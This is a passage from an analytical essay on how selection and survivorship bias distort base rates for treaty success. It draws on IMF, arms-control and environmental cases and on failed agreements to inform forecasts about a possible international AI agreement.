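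This selection could bias the result in either direction. Prominent treaties tend to get more money, staff and public attention, so obscure ones may achieve even less. But prominent treaties often tackle problems such as climate change or torture, where governments have strong reasons to cheat. Many obscure ones set technical standards that every party wants the others to follow. If those treaties mostly work, the review understates how well treaties work overall. Publication bias would also tend to exaggerate effects.

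The success rate of evaluated treaties reveals little about the success rate of all treaties. Suppose that evaluated treaties make up 10% of all treaties among three or more states, and that 40% of them work. The overall success rate would be 22% if 20% of the other treaties work, and 58% if 60% of them do. An AI accord would probably be prominent and contentious, so the evaluated treaties may be a better reference class for it than the full population, provided that it would also resemble them in membership and purpose.

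### Compliance with shallow treaties

The lawyer Louis Henkin remarked that almost all nations keep almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* asks whether the law causes this or whether they would have acted the same way without it. Political scientists had been arguing about this since the 1990s, when scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young reported that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had contributed little to it. They blamed most violations on ambiguous texts, weak administrations or unexpected social and economic changes, and proposed technical help, transparency and better ways to settle disputes.

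*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance with treaties is good but disputes what others concluded from it. The paper compares that reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. In the example, a school board member finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break.

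On this view, the important thing about a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues argue that most treaties that limit harmful behaviour, such as high tariffs or arms increases, are shallow, so states gain little by breaking them and the treaties need little enforcement. If Sunstein is right about American self-interest, even the Montreal Protocol did not cause all of the American cuts in CFCs.

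Downs and colleagues use a model to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Larger cuts benefit both, but the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs only two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

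The limit exists because governments care less about the future than about the present. In the model, a benefit one period ahead is worth 95% as much as the same benefit now. If the treaty is worth *B* per period, the loss from going without it for *n* periods is *B* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ). That loss is about 1.85*B* for two periods and 19*B* if the treaty is lost forever. If a single period of cheating gains a country more than 19*B*, no punishment of this kind will deter it. An AI agreement could face a tighter limit if brief cheating gave one country a lasting lead, because a return to open competition would then do little to punish that country.

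The model explains how states can comply well with a treaty that has little effect, but it cannot show that any given treaty is shallow. Showing that requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on conditions at the time of signing or on the trend before it, and they admit that both measures are crude.

### A test with the IMF

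A closer test used data on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. They cannot formally withdraw their acceptance, and the IMF offers no direct reward for it. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after she accounted for measurable differences between states.

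*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalysed Simmons's data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had signed the treaty restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for states that had not. From this comparison alone, the treaty would appear to have reduced the rate of restrictions by 50 percentage points.

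Much of the change came before states signed. Among those that eventually did, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years beforehand. After accounting for other measurable factors, von Stein could not distinguish their behaviour in those years from that of states that had already signed. This fits the IMF's usual practice of urging countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

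Von Stein also suspected that signatories differed in ways nobody could measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She used a model that estimates the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, with unmeasured factors allowed to influence both. She estimated the treaty's effect at about 13 points and concluded that the legal commitment had little power of its own to constrain states.

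Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them. A government that means to comply when it signs may later be tempted to break its promise, for example in a currency crisis, but the harm to its reputation may stop it. They also argued that governments may remove restrictions early because they plan to sign. If so, the treaty caused part of the change that came before signing.

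Simmons and Hopkins also objected that Von Stein's model included a variable that almost perfectly predicted whether a state had signed, which made its estimates unreliable, and that she had changed several things at once. When they removed only the correction for hidden factors from her model, the estimated effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points for states that had restricted payments in the current year, and from 12.9 to 16.4 for those that had last done so a year earlier. Selection thus explained about four points, and most of the gap between 27 and 13 came from how the two models handled time.

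Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with non-signatories that were similar on measured characteristics, and found effects close to Simmons's original estimate. In one matched group, restrictions before signing fell only from 70.5% to 65.9%. Matching makes the result less dependent on the choice of model, but it cannot remove unmeasured differences, which were von Stein's main concern. Their reply therefore weakens the case for her estimate but does not rule out her explanation.

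Judging by the estimates of 13 and 27 points, the raw 50-point gap overstates the treaty's effect by a factor of roughly two to four. This rough range comes from one economic rule, and both estimates apply to states that had recently restricted payments. In the uncorrected version of von Stein's model, the effect was only about two points for states that had gone at least two years without restrictions.

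The effect also depends on which states are being considered. Using von Stein's model, Simmons and Hopkins estimated an effect of 14 points for a typical signatory and 10 for a typical non-signatory, although the margins of error overlap. An AI treaty might have to change the behaviour of a government that would rather not join, and estimates from willing members could overstate the treaty's effect on that government.

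## Agreements that are rarely cited or were never concluded

Studies of treaty effects mostly cover treaties that took effect and lasted long enough to produce data. Many agreements did neither, and others have lasted for decades with little attention from non-specialists. The ten agreements below were chosen to show the range of what can happen to a treaty, so they can't be used to estimate how often treaties succeed or fail.

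| Agreement | Aim | Who joined | Fate | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty on submarines and gas, 1922 | Protect merchant ships; ban gas in war | Four of five signatories ratified | Never in force | France rejected the submarine rules |
| Arms trade convention, 1925 | Supervise arms sales between countries | Twelve states by early 1931, five of them conditionally | Never in force | Governments waited for each other |
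| International Trade Organization charter, 1948 | Set rules for world trade and a body to run them | More than 50 signed; two had ratified by October 1949 | Never in force | The US Congress did not act |
| Antarctic minerals convention, 1988 | Regulate mining | No state ratified | Never in force | Australia and France wanted a ban |
| START II, 1993 | Cut American and Russian warheads | Both legislatures approved it | Never in force | Dispute over missile defence |
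| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ban nuclear explosions | 178 states had consented by May 2025 | Not in force | Nine required states are missing |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Share the Moon's resources | 17 parties | In force since 1984 | Only five ratifications needed |
| Rush-Bagot agreement, 1817 | Limit warships on the Great Lakes | United States and Britain, later Canada | In force | Both sides adapted it |
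| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Keep nuclear weapons off the ocean floor | More than 90 parties | In force since 1972 | Low cost of complying |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Prevent clashes between warships | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | In force | Useful to both navies |

### The forgotten Washington treaty

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed two arms treaties in Washington. One, the Washington Naval Treaty, capped their battleships, and Finke uses it as a precedent for AI. The signatories never completed the other, whose text is in the State Department's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922). It required submarines, like other warships, to search a merchant ship before seizing it and to bring everyone on board to safety before sinking it. Anyone who broke these rules could be tried as if for piracy, even if they had followed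 orders. Article V banned the use of poisonous gas in war.

The treaty could take effect only if all five signatories ratified it. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the later gas ban, France refused because of the submarine rules, so the treaty's ban on gas never took effect either. The gas ban had also nearly failed during the conference. A committee had concluded that governments could not prohibit the production of poisonous chemicals, because industry needed most of them. It proposed allowing gas against military targets and restricting it only against centres of civilian population. The United States intervened to block that proposal, and the conference adopted the wording of Article V instead.

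By 1930 British politicians were already confusing the two treaties. In an exchange recorded in Hansard (1930), the official record of Parliament, a member asked how many signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty had ratified the submarine rules "contained in that Treaty". The prime minister replied that every signatory except France had ratified them, so they had never come into force. In a follow-up answer, he too placed the submarine article in the Washington Naval Treaty. A reader of that exchange could easily conclude that there was only one treaty.

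Zanders notes that in League of Nations documents "Geneva Protocol" meant a 1924 agreement on settling disputes peacefully, which never entered into force. Today it usually means the 1925 gas protocol, which did take effect, so a search for the name mainly finds the later agreement.

### A convention that lost to its own side agreement

The 1925 protocol came out of a six-week conference in Geneva, where 44 delegations met under the League of Nations to negotiate a convention on the international arms trade. The United States proposed that the convention also cover chemical weapons, and Poland proposed adding bacteriological ones. Delegates could not find a way to separate chemicals for war from chemicals for industry, because they were the same compounds. A trade ban would also have favoured countries that could make gas at home over those that would have to buy it.

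The conference therefore moved gas and bacteria into a separate one-page protocol that banned their use in war but not their production. Its core wording came from Article V of the failed Washington treaty. The protocol entered into general force in February 1928 and had 147 parties in June 2025, by Zanders's count. He also credits it with preparing the way for the BWC, so one of the three most famous treaties in AI governance writing is partly based on a treaty that never took effect.

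The conference was held to produce an arms trade convention, which NTI notes has not entered into force. This was largely because several governments made their acceptance depend on other powers ratifying first. According to Hansard (1931), eleven governments had ratified it by February 1931 and Australia had acceded, but only six of these twelve acceptances were unconditional. Britain, Denmark, France, Sweden and Australia had each specified that theirs would not count until certain other powers ratified, and Poland had exempted itself from two articles.

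According to an earlier answer in Hansard, Britain was waiting for nine countries to ratify, including Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. By February 1931 only Spain and Sweden had ratified, and Sweden was itself waiting for others. The condition is understandable because a government that restricted its arms exports alone could lose sales to countries that did not. But if enough governments set the same condition, none of them will ratify first. Chip exporters negotiating an AI agreement could face the same difficulty.

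Britain tried to break the deadlock by proposing a conference of the signatories. Hansard reports that the proposal prompted several more ratifications, but the League's Council postponed the matter until preparations for a wider disarmament conference had finished. In May 1934 the government reported one further accession, by Iraq. When asked how many more the convention needed, the minister could not say without notice (Hansard, 1934).

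The earlier parliamentary answer treated France's ratification as unconditional, while the 1931 answer treated it as conditional, so researchers should check ratifications against the depositary's own list.

### The International Trade Organization

After the Second World War, governments planned a trade body to work alongside the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In *The International Trade Organization*, the historian Richard Toye traces the idea to 1916, when the American congressman Cordell Hull proposed a permanent trade congress. Toye writes that American and British officials had agreed on an outline by the end of 1945. Eighteen countries discussed a draft charter in London in 1946, and 23 did so in Geneva the next year, before a larger conference at Havana finished the text in 1948.

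Wider participation changed the charter. India, China, Brazil and others wanted to use import quotas to build up their industries, and Britain wanted to keep its trade preferences within the empire. The United States gathered a coalition against Britain's demands but had to accept other exemptions to do so. These concessions helped to secure agreement at Havana but made American ratification less likely. Committed free traders opposed the charter because it had too many exceptions, and protectionists opposed it because it would lower trade barriers.

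In April 1949, President Truman asked Congress to authorise membership in the International Trade Organization (Truman 1949). Other governments mostly waited, and by the end of October only Australia and Liberia had ratified its charter. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950), Secretary of State Dean Acheson told colleagues that the bill had "gotten nowhere in Congress" and proposed dropping it. The State Department's *394.31/12–450* (1950), a telegram to American diplomats, lists the arguments they could use to explain the decision: approval by many legislatures would take too long, it was a bad time to launch another large organisation, and events had made parts of the charter obsolete or unnecessary.

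The charter was never voted down, so its failure is hard to date. Governments had intended the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as a temporary arrangement until the organisation opened, but the agreement continued without the organisation. In 1950 it still had no permanent secretariat, yet it later produced two of the largest intended effects in the Hoffman review. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, is a common precedent in proposals for AI institutions. A dataset of treaties would record the charter as a failure and the General Agreement as a success, although both came from the same negotiations.

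### Three later agreements that did not take effect

The Antarctic minerals convention of 1988 would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict conditions. It could not take effect without the states that claim Antarctic territory, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, opposed it because they wanted to ban mining altogether. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members adopted a protocol in Madrid that bans mining, and it has been in force since 1998. Counting the convention as a failed attempt to protect Antarctica would be misleading, because its collapse led to a stricter rule.

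START II would have cut American and Russian strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 each and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate approved it in 1996. The Russian parliament approved it in 2000, on condition that the United States accepted related agreements about the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The Senate never approved those agreements. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and a day later Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. SORT set lower warhead limits but did not restore the ban on multiple warheads. A researcher who counted only the two legislatures' approvals would have classed START II as a success.

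The United Nations lists 178 states as having consented to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but as of October 2026 it is not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states it requires. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Ratifications by other states cannot bring the treaty into force.

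All six of these failed agreements had some later effect. Later treaties reused their wording, their negotiations produced a more successful agreement, or a successor took over part of their purpose. In the case of the test ban, an organisation and a monitoring network are operating even though the treaty is not in force. This pattern is probably due in part to survivorship bias. Historians often find a failed text by tracing the origins of a later success, so a draft that led to nothing is less likely to appear in a list like this one.

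### Agreements in force that few people notice

The Moon Agreement shows how much the rules on entry into force can affect a success rate. It needed only five ratifications, which it had by 1984. It calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to setting up a system to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 reduced the number of parties to 17. A study that defines success as entry into force would still count the Moon Agreement as a success and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which ten times as many states have ratified, as a failure.

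The Rush-Bagot agreement, an exchange of notes after the War of 1812, restricts the United States and Britain to a few small armed vessels on the Great Lakes. Either side can end it with six months' notice. The United States gave notice during its Civil War but withdrew it a few months later. The parties have since reinterpreted the limits several times, for example so that they could build warships on the lakes during the Second World War. The agreement has lasted more than two centuries partly because the parties did not insist on its original terms.

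The Incidents at Sea agreement also has modest aims. It sets rules for how American and Soviet, now Russian, ships and aircraft behave near each other, such as a ban on simulated attacks, and provides for yearly reviews. It renews every three years unless a party gives notice, and it does not limit how many ships either side can have. It is therefore a reasonable precedent for an agreement on how rival AI developers or militaries should communicate in an emergency, but a weak one for a cap on what they build.

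The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone of 12 miles. Submarines could already hide missiles more effectively, so the parties probably gave up little by accepting the ban. It is a shallow treaty in the terms of Downs and colleagues. Its survival for more than fifty years is weak evidence of how long states would accept a ban on a weapon they wanted.

Replacing the famous treaties with a sample of forgotten disasters would leave out quiet survivors such as these and produce another biased estimate.

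### Policy areas without a treaty

The Havana Charter also contained rules against cartels and other restraints on competition. The General Agreement had none, so when the charter failed, international competition policy had no treaty. *International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) describes six areas, including competition policy, and urges political scientists to study agreements that states never made.

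The essay counts a policy area without a treaty as a nonregime only if at least three countries already have their own policy on it, because otherwise there is little reason to expect an international one. A weak or ineffective treaty still counts as a regime.

Dimitrov and colleagues divide nonregimes by how far governments got. In Type A, governments never made a serious effort to reach an agreement. In Type B, they began negotiating but remain stuck. In Type C, they tried, failed and gave up. The Baruch Plan would fit Type C after its talks ended, though the same policy area could return to Type B if governments resumed negotiations.

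The two economic cases stalled mainly because of differences between the United States and the European Union. On competition policy, the EU favoured a binding code in the World Trade Organization. The United States, which enforces its competition law largely through courts, preferred voluntary cooperation. On information privacy, the EU threatened in 1995 to cut off data transfers to the United States. The dispute led to the Safe Harbor arrangement in 2000, but many American businesses did not comply, and the essay still classes the area as a nonregime.

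The forest negotiations failed more visibly. From 1995 to 2000 delegates held eight rounds of talks and produced a long list of non-binding proposals but no convention. They then created the United Nations Forum on Forests. Dimitrov, who observed its sessions, found that both opponents and supporters of a treaty wanted a weak forum and helped to remove its powers. Opponents wanted a forum that could not interfere with their policies, while supporters thought its failure would show that a treaty was necessary.

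Coral reefs are the only Type A case among the six. About 80 governments took part in an informal initiative to protect reefs, but none made a systematic effort to negotiate a treaty. This is surprising because the usual opponents were absent. Tourism and pharmaceutical companies had an interest in healthy reefs, and several powerful states had strong domestic policies to protect them.

The remaining two cases concern weapons. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to reduce their tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range than strategic ones. The promises were not binding and did not provide for inspections. States without nuclear weapons later pressed for a formal agreement, but they had little leverage. Their strongest threat was to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but leaving would have undermined the disarmament they wanted.

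Small arms, such as pistols and assault rifles, were the only weapons used in 46 of 49 regional conflicts between 1990 and 2000, according to a count cited in the essay. A UN conference in 2001 produced a non-binding programme of action against the illegal trade in small arms. The programme left out legal sales, which many exporting governments wanted to protect.

### What a study of successes cannot test

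Dimitrov and colleagues argue that most comparative research on how treaties form includes only cases that produced one. Researchers look for a feature those cases share and infer that it helped, but the feature may be just as common in cases that produced no treaty.

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who agree on a problem and advise governments about it. Studies of environmental treaties treat such networks as very important. Yet scientists were also active on coral reefs, where no treaty followed. A network of arms experts helped put small arms on the UN's agenda, but governments then narrowed the talks to illegal trade.

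Suppose researchers study 20 treaties and find that experts were active in 18 of them. They then add 20 policy areas that have no treaty. If experts were active in 18 of those as well, half of the areas have a treaty whether or not experts were active, so expert activity is unrelated to the outcome. If experts were active in only six of the added areas, 18 of the 24 areas with experts (75%) have a treaty, compared with 2 of the 16 without (12.5%). Both cases include the same 20 treaties, so studying those treaties further could not show which case is true.

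A sample of successes can still disprove some claims. In this example, two treaties came about without active experts, so experts are not strictly necessary. The coral reef case shows that they are not sufficient. Experts could still make a treaty more likely.

The two environmental cases suggest a more specific explanation. Scientists had good evidence that forests and reefs were declining but much weaker evidence of harm across borders, so governments had less reason to think they needed each other's help. With ozone, one country's chemicals could clearly harm others. Someone who credits scientists' warnings for the Montreal Protocol, and expects warnings about AI to have the same effect, should therefore ask what the warnings establish as well as how many experts support them.

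The essay cannot test this explanation, because its six cases include no successes. Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are tentative and recommend comparing nonregimes with similar areas that do have treaties. They caution that the causes of failure may not simply be the reverse of the causes of success. For example, a treaty might need several favourable conditions at once, while a single determined opponent could block it.

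The political scientist Arild Underdal warned in 2002, in a passage the essay quotes, that perhaps "the entire field of regime analysis is biased in favor of positive findings". In *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), Julia Gray, who counted the zombie organisations, argues that recording only whether an organisation exists, or whether its formal rules change, misses much of what happens to it. She adds that the current setbacks of many organisations look less extraordinary once inertia and decline are included. Leaving out inertia could therefore make people too optimistic about past cooperation and too alarmed by its present troubles.

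### Whether unmade agreements can be counted

One objection is that agreements nobody made cannot be counted. They have no text, date or list of parties, and anyone can invent more of them. States have no treaty on street litter or worldwide rule on the width of railway tracks, but it would be absurd to count either as a failure of diplomacy.

The essay's answer is to count policy areas instead of imaginary treaties, and to include an area only if an agreement was a realistic possibility. States must have been able to gain from cooperating, with at least one other favourable condition present, such as public debate that presented an agreement as desirable, pressure from campaign groups, or support from the most powerful state. The rule adapts a principle from James Mahoney and Gary Goertz, who argued in 2004 that researchers should leave out negative cases in which the outcome was impossible.

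This rule keeps the list from being endless. It excludes street litter, for example, because countries have little to gain from managing it together. It also requires a researcher to state which gains were possible and which other condition was present, so critics can dispute those specific claims.

But the rule requires difficult judgements about what states could have gained. The essay includes forests because cooperation seemed to offer benefits, then attributes the lack of a treaty partly to a lack of evidence that countries depended on each other. Even diplomats who wanted a forest treaty admitted that national policies could deal with the problem. If they were right, a treaty may have offered little, and a stricter researcher might have left forests out. The second condition is easier to meet, because almost any issue with an active campaign qualifies.

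The result also depends on how researchers draw the boundaries between policy areas. A binding UN protocol on illegal firearms took effect in 2005, two years before the essay appeared, and a European convention on data protection took effect in 1985. Small arms and privacy count as nonregimes only if these agreements are too narrow, in subject or membership, to cover those areas. A researcher who treated tropical, temperate and boreal forests as separate areas could count three failures instead of one.

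The result of a count also depends on when it is made. In 2013 states adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms and regulates legal sales, and it took effect the next year. A count that recorded a failure in 2007 would therefore have recorded a success in 2015. The essay suggests treating nonregimes as incomplete observations, as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a study ends. This avoids declaring a permanent failure too early, but the researcher still has to decide when the waiting period began.

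The essay's labels are not fully consistent. It says competition policy returned to Type A after the Havana Charter failed, but its definitions place an area where governments tried and gave up in Type C. Two researchers could apply the rule separately and compare their lists to measure how often such disagreements occur.

A representative sample of nonregimes can help to test what causes agreement, even if nobody knows how many nonregimes exist. In the invented example with six active expert communities among the failures, the odds of a treaty were 3 to 1 with experts and 1 to 7 without, a ratio of 21. That ratio should stay about the same if researchers sample 200 areas without a treaty instead of 20, provided that both samples are representative. Researchers cannot use such a sample to estimate the overall share of areas that get a treaty, because they chose how many areas of each kind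 to include.

Forecasters who need a base rate could start by listing negotiations that governments formally opened. These leave mandates, drafts and records of meetings, so two people compiling the list separately are more likely to agree on what belongs. The list would include the negotiations on forests and the failed talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, but not coral reefs, because governments never opened treaty talks on them. The share of listed negotiations that produced a treaty would be an estimate of the chance that negotiations succeed once they begin. The chance that they begin at all would need a separate estimate.

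## How far the choice of treaties moves the base rate

Writers do not choose the treaties they cite at random from a full list of negotiations. How much their choices distort a base rate depends on the true success rate and the selection ratio.

### The selection formula

Suppose states negotiated 1,000 agreements and 300 of them succeeded, a true success rate of 30%. Suppose also that writers cite 3% of the successes and 1% of the failures, or 9 successes and 7 failures, so the selection ratio is 3. A reader who counts only those 16 agreements finds a success rate of 56%, almost double the true one.

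The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. Let *p* be the true success rate, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of successes and failures that writers cite. Out of *N* agreements, they cite *N* × *p* × *a* successes and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *b* failures. Dividing the first number by the second removes *N*:

odds in the cited set = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*a* / *b*] = true odds × selection ratio

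In the example, the true odds are 300 to 700, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives 1.29, or 9 to 7. The rate is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The formula also covers a bias towards failure. If writers cite 1% of the successes and 2% of the failures, the ratio is 0.5. They then cite 3 successes and 14 failures, so the same true success rate of 30% looks like 18%. The table shows the apparent success rate for other combinations.

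| True success rate | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 18% | 39% | 56% | 81% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% | 75% | 91% |
| 77% | 63% | 83% | 91% | 97% |
| 90% | 82% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

A ratio of 3 makes a true success rate of 30% look 26 points higher, but a true rate of 90% look only six points higher. Biased citation can't add much when nearly every agreement succeeds, although it can still hide most of the failures. In the last row, a ratio of 3 makes a true failure rate of 10% look like less than 4%.

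Records, memory and deliberate choice all contribute to the ratio, and their contributions multiply. Suppose successes are twice as likely as failures to leave a record a writer can find, and recorded successes are 1.5 times as likely as recorded failures to come to mind. If the writer wants warnings, and so is half as likely to pick a remembered success as a remembered failure, the overall ratio is 2 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 1.5. Availability bias and survivorship bias can therefore reinforce each other or partly cancel out.

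A forecaster who has only a cited set can reverse the formula and estimate the true rate by dividing the set's odds by an assumed ratio. Of the 12 agreements that at least two of the five AI governance texts named, 11 took effect, which gives odds of 11 to 1. The true rate is then 79% if the ratio is 3 and 69% if it is 5. The method does not work when the cited set contains no failures, because the rate stays at 100% whatever ratio the forecaster assumes.

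### Coding Finke's eight agreements

The eight agreements or pairs of agreements that Finke surveyed are a set of this kind. He studied how such agreements end, not how often they succeed, and he offers no base rate. The coding in the table below is not his. It records whether each agreement took effect and whether it was still in force in mid-November 2026.

Finke's START entry is the 1991 treaty, now usually called START I, whose successors were SORT and New START. The Arms Control Association says it entered into force in December 1994, more than three years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus first had to agree to return their nuclear weapons to Russia. Coding New START instead would move the end date from 2009 to 2026 but would not change either outcome. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that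 once New START expired, no treaty between Washington and Moscow capped their strategic nuclear weapons, which had not been the case for decades.

Two details in Finke's appendix need correcting, though neither affects the coding. He writes that Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a 24-year period, although a few lines earlier he correctly gives the minimum term as about 14 years. The treaty took effect in August 1923, and Japan's notice of December 1934 ended its participation two years later, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*. Finke also gives the notice period for leaving the NPT as six months, but it is three months, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports.

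| Agreement | Signed or adopted | Took effect | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | Expired in 2009 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | February 1922 | August 1923 | Ended in 1936 |
| NPT | July 1968 | March 1970 | In force |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | July 2017 | January 2021 | In force |
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | October 1972 | Ended in 2002 |
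| BWC | April 1972 | March 1975 | In force |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | In force |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | March 1985; September 1987 | September 1988; January 1989 | In force |

The NPT is the entry most exposed to current events. Iran's parliament was debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews. Iran's departure would not end the treaty for the other parties, so the NPT's code would stay the same, though many people would probably see the treaty as less successful.

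### What the eight show about entry into force

All eight entries took effect, compared with 77% of the multilateral treaties in the 1968 count that the Union of International Associations reports. With only eight cases, the 23-point gap could be due to chance.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a margin of error on a share from a small sample. When all *n* cases are successes, the lower end of the 95% interval is *n* / (*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. For eight out of eight, the interval runs from 8 / 11.84, or about 68%, to 100%. This range includes 77%, so the result is consistent with these treaties taking effect at the ordinary rate. If 77% of all treaties take effect, a random draw of eight would contain no failures about 12% of the time. A sample with no failures would need at least 13 treaties for the interval to exclude 77%.

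This calculation treats the eight as independent random draws, but they were neither independent nor random. A writer who studies exit clauses has little reason to look at a treaty that never took effect, because no state ever needed to leave it. For example, the United States and Russia signed START II between START I and SORT, but it never took effect, and Finke's account of the series doesn't mention it. His topic is probably enough to explain the missing failures, without any lapse of memory.

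### What they show about survival

Five of the eight (63%) were still in force, close to the 61% survival rate in the broadest count of intergovernmental organisations that Dijkstra and Debre cite. This implies a selection ratio of about 1.1. In these data, cited agreements differ visibly from the wider population in how often they entered into force, but not in how often they survived. The comparison is rough because it sets treaties against organisations, and the Wilson interval for five out of eight runs from 31% to 86%, so it could miss a moderate bias in either direction.

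The age of the treaties affects the result too. The Paris Agreement has been in force for ten years and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons for less than six, so neither has had as long to fail as the NPT. The other six took effect more than 20 years ago. Four of them lasted at least 20 years, including the ABM Treaty, which lasted almost 30. Asking how many treaties reach a given age avoids counting a young treaty as a long-lived one.

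Splitting the grouped entries changes the figures slightly. If START I, SORT, New START, the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol each count separately, the list has 11 agreements, all of which took effect, and six (55%) are still in force.

The definition of success moves the survival figure much further. According to Finke, no state with nuclear weapons has signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. He also reports that by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted the emission plans due in February. A strict coder who counted neither treaty as a success would be left with three of eight, or 38%. A more generous coder might keep all five and add START I, because both sides completed its cuts in 2001 and it then ran to its agreed end, which would give six of eight, or 75%.

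### A selection ratio for organisations

Dijkstra and Debre's data allow a better estimate of the effect of prominence, because they include organisations that died as well as those that survived. Before the corrections to individual cases, Dijkstra and Debre classed 137 of the 394 surviving organisations as major (35%), compared with 16 of the 140 dead ones (11%). For a writer who cites only major organisations, the selection ratio is the first share divided by the second, or about 3.0. The rounded death rates of 10% for major organisations and 26% for all organisations give about 3.2.

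Dijkstra and Debre's five corrections lower the ratio to 2.3. Citing only major organisations therefore inflates the survival rate by 13 to 16 percentage points.

If AI governance writers had an equally strong preference for treaties that took effect, a true rate of 77% would look like about 90%. The tally of five texts gives a similar figure, 92% (11 out of 12), but the match may be a coincidence because the interval runs from 65% to 99%. There is also no strong reason to expect the same ratio, because a treaty awaiting ratification often has no staff to defend it.

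Readers also meet some treaties more often than others, which could strengthen the bias, but there is little sign of this in the tally. Counting each of its 33 mentions separately, instead of each agreement once, raises the share that took effect from 92% to 94% and the share still in force from 50% to 52%. The NPT's five mentions raise the share still in force, but New START's four almost offset them.

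### Checking citations against a complete list

Estimating the selection ratio for treaties directly requires a list compiled without regard to success. The Arms Control Association's summary of nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow comes close. It covers eight signed treaties: the ABM Treaty, the SALT I interim agreement, SALT II, the INF Treaty, START I, START II, SORT and New START. Six of the eight (75%) took effect.

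SALT II and START II are the exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979 to limit missiles and bombers. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate not to consider the treaty, and the Senate never returned to it. Both governments still promised to keep to its terms, but in 1986 President Reagan announced that he would no longer base decisions on it.

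Five of the six treaties that took effect appear in at least two of the five AI governance texts. Neither of the two that never took effect, SALT II and START II, appears in more than one. Someone who used those five treaties as a sample would conclude that every treaty takes effect, which is 25 percentage points above the actual rate of 75%.

The observed selection ratio is infinite because none of the failures were cited. A common correction for such small tables adds half a case to each of the four groups (cited and uncited successes, cited and uncited failures), which gives a ratio of about 4.7. If citation were unrelated to taking effect, both failures would still be among the three uncited treaties about 11% of the time. The result is in the expected direction but too weak to establish a ratio, and the analysis would be easy to extend with more treaties and more texts.

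The survival rate, by contrast, does not depend on which of the eight treaties are cited. Masters and Baumgartner note in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* that the last of them has now expired, so any selection gives a survival rate of zero.

That zero depends on limiting the list to treaties that restrict nuclear forces or missile defences. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* points out that several Cold War agreements between the two countries remain in force, including one from September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war. These agreements are meant to prevent miscalculation and do not limit either side's arsenal.

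### How small errors multiply

A proposal has to pass several stages to have a lasting effect. If a forecaster overestimates the chance of success at each stage, the errors compound. The rates in the next table are hypothetical, and each applies only to agreements that passed the previous stage. The last two columns show how the rates would look with a selection ratio of 1.5 or 3 at every stage.

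| Stage | Hypothetical true rate | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
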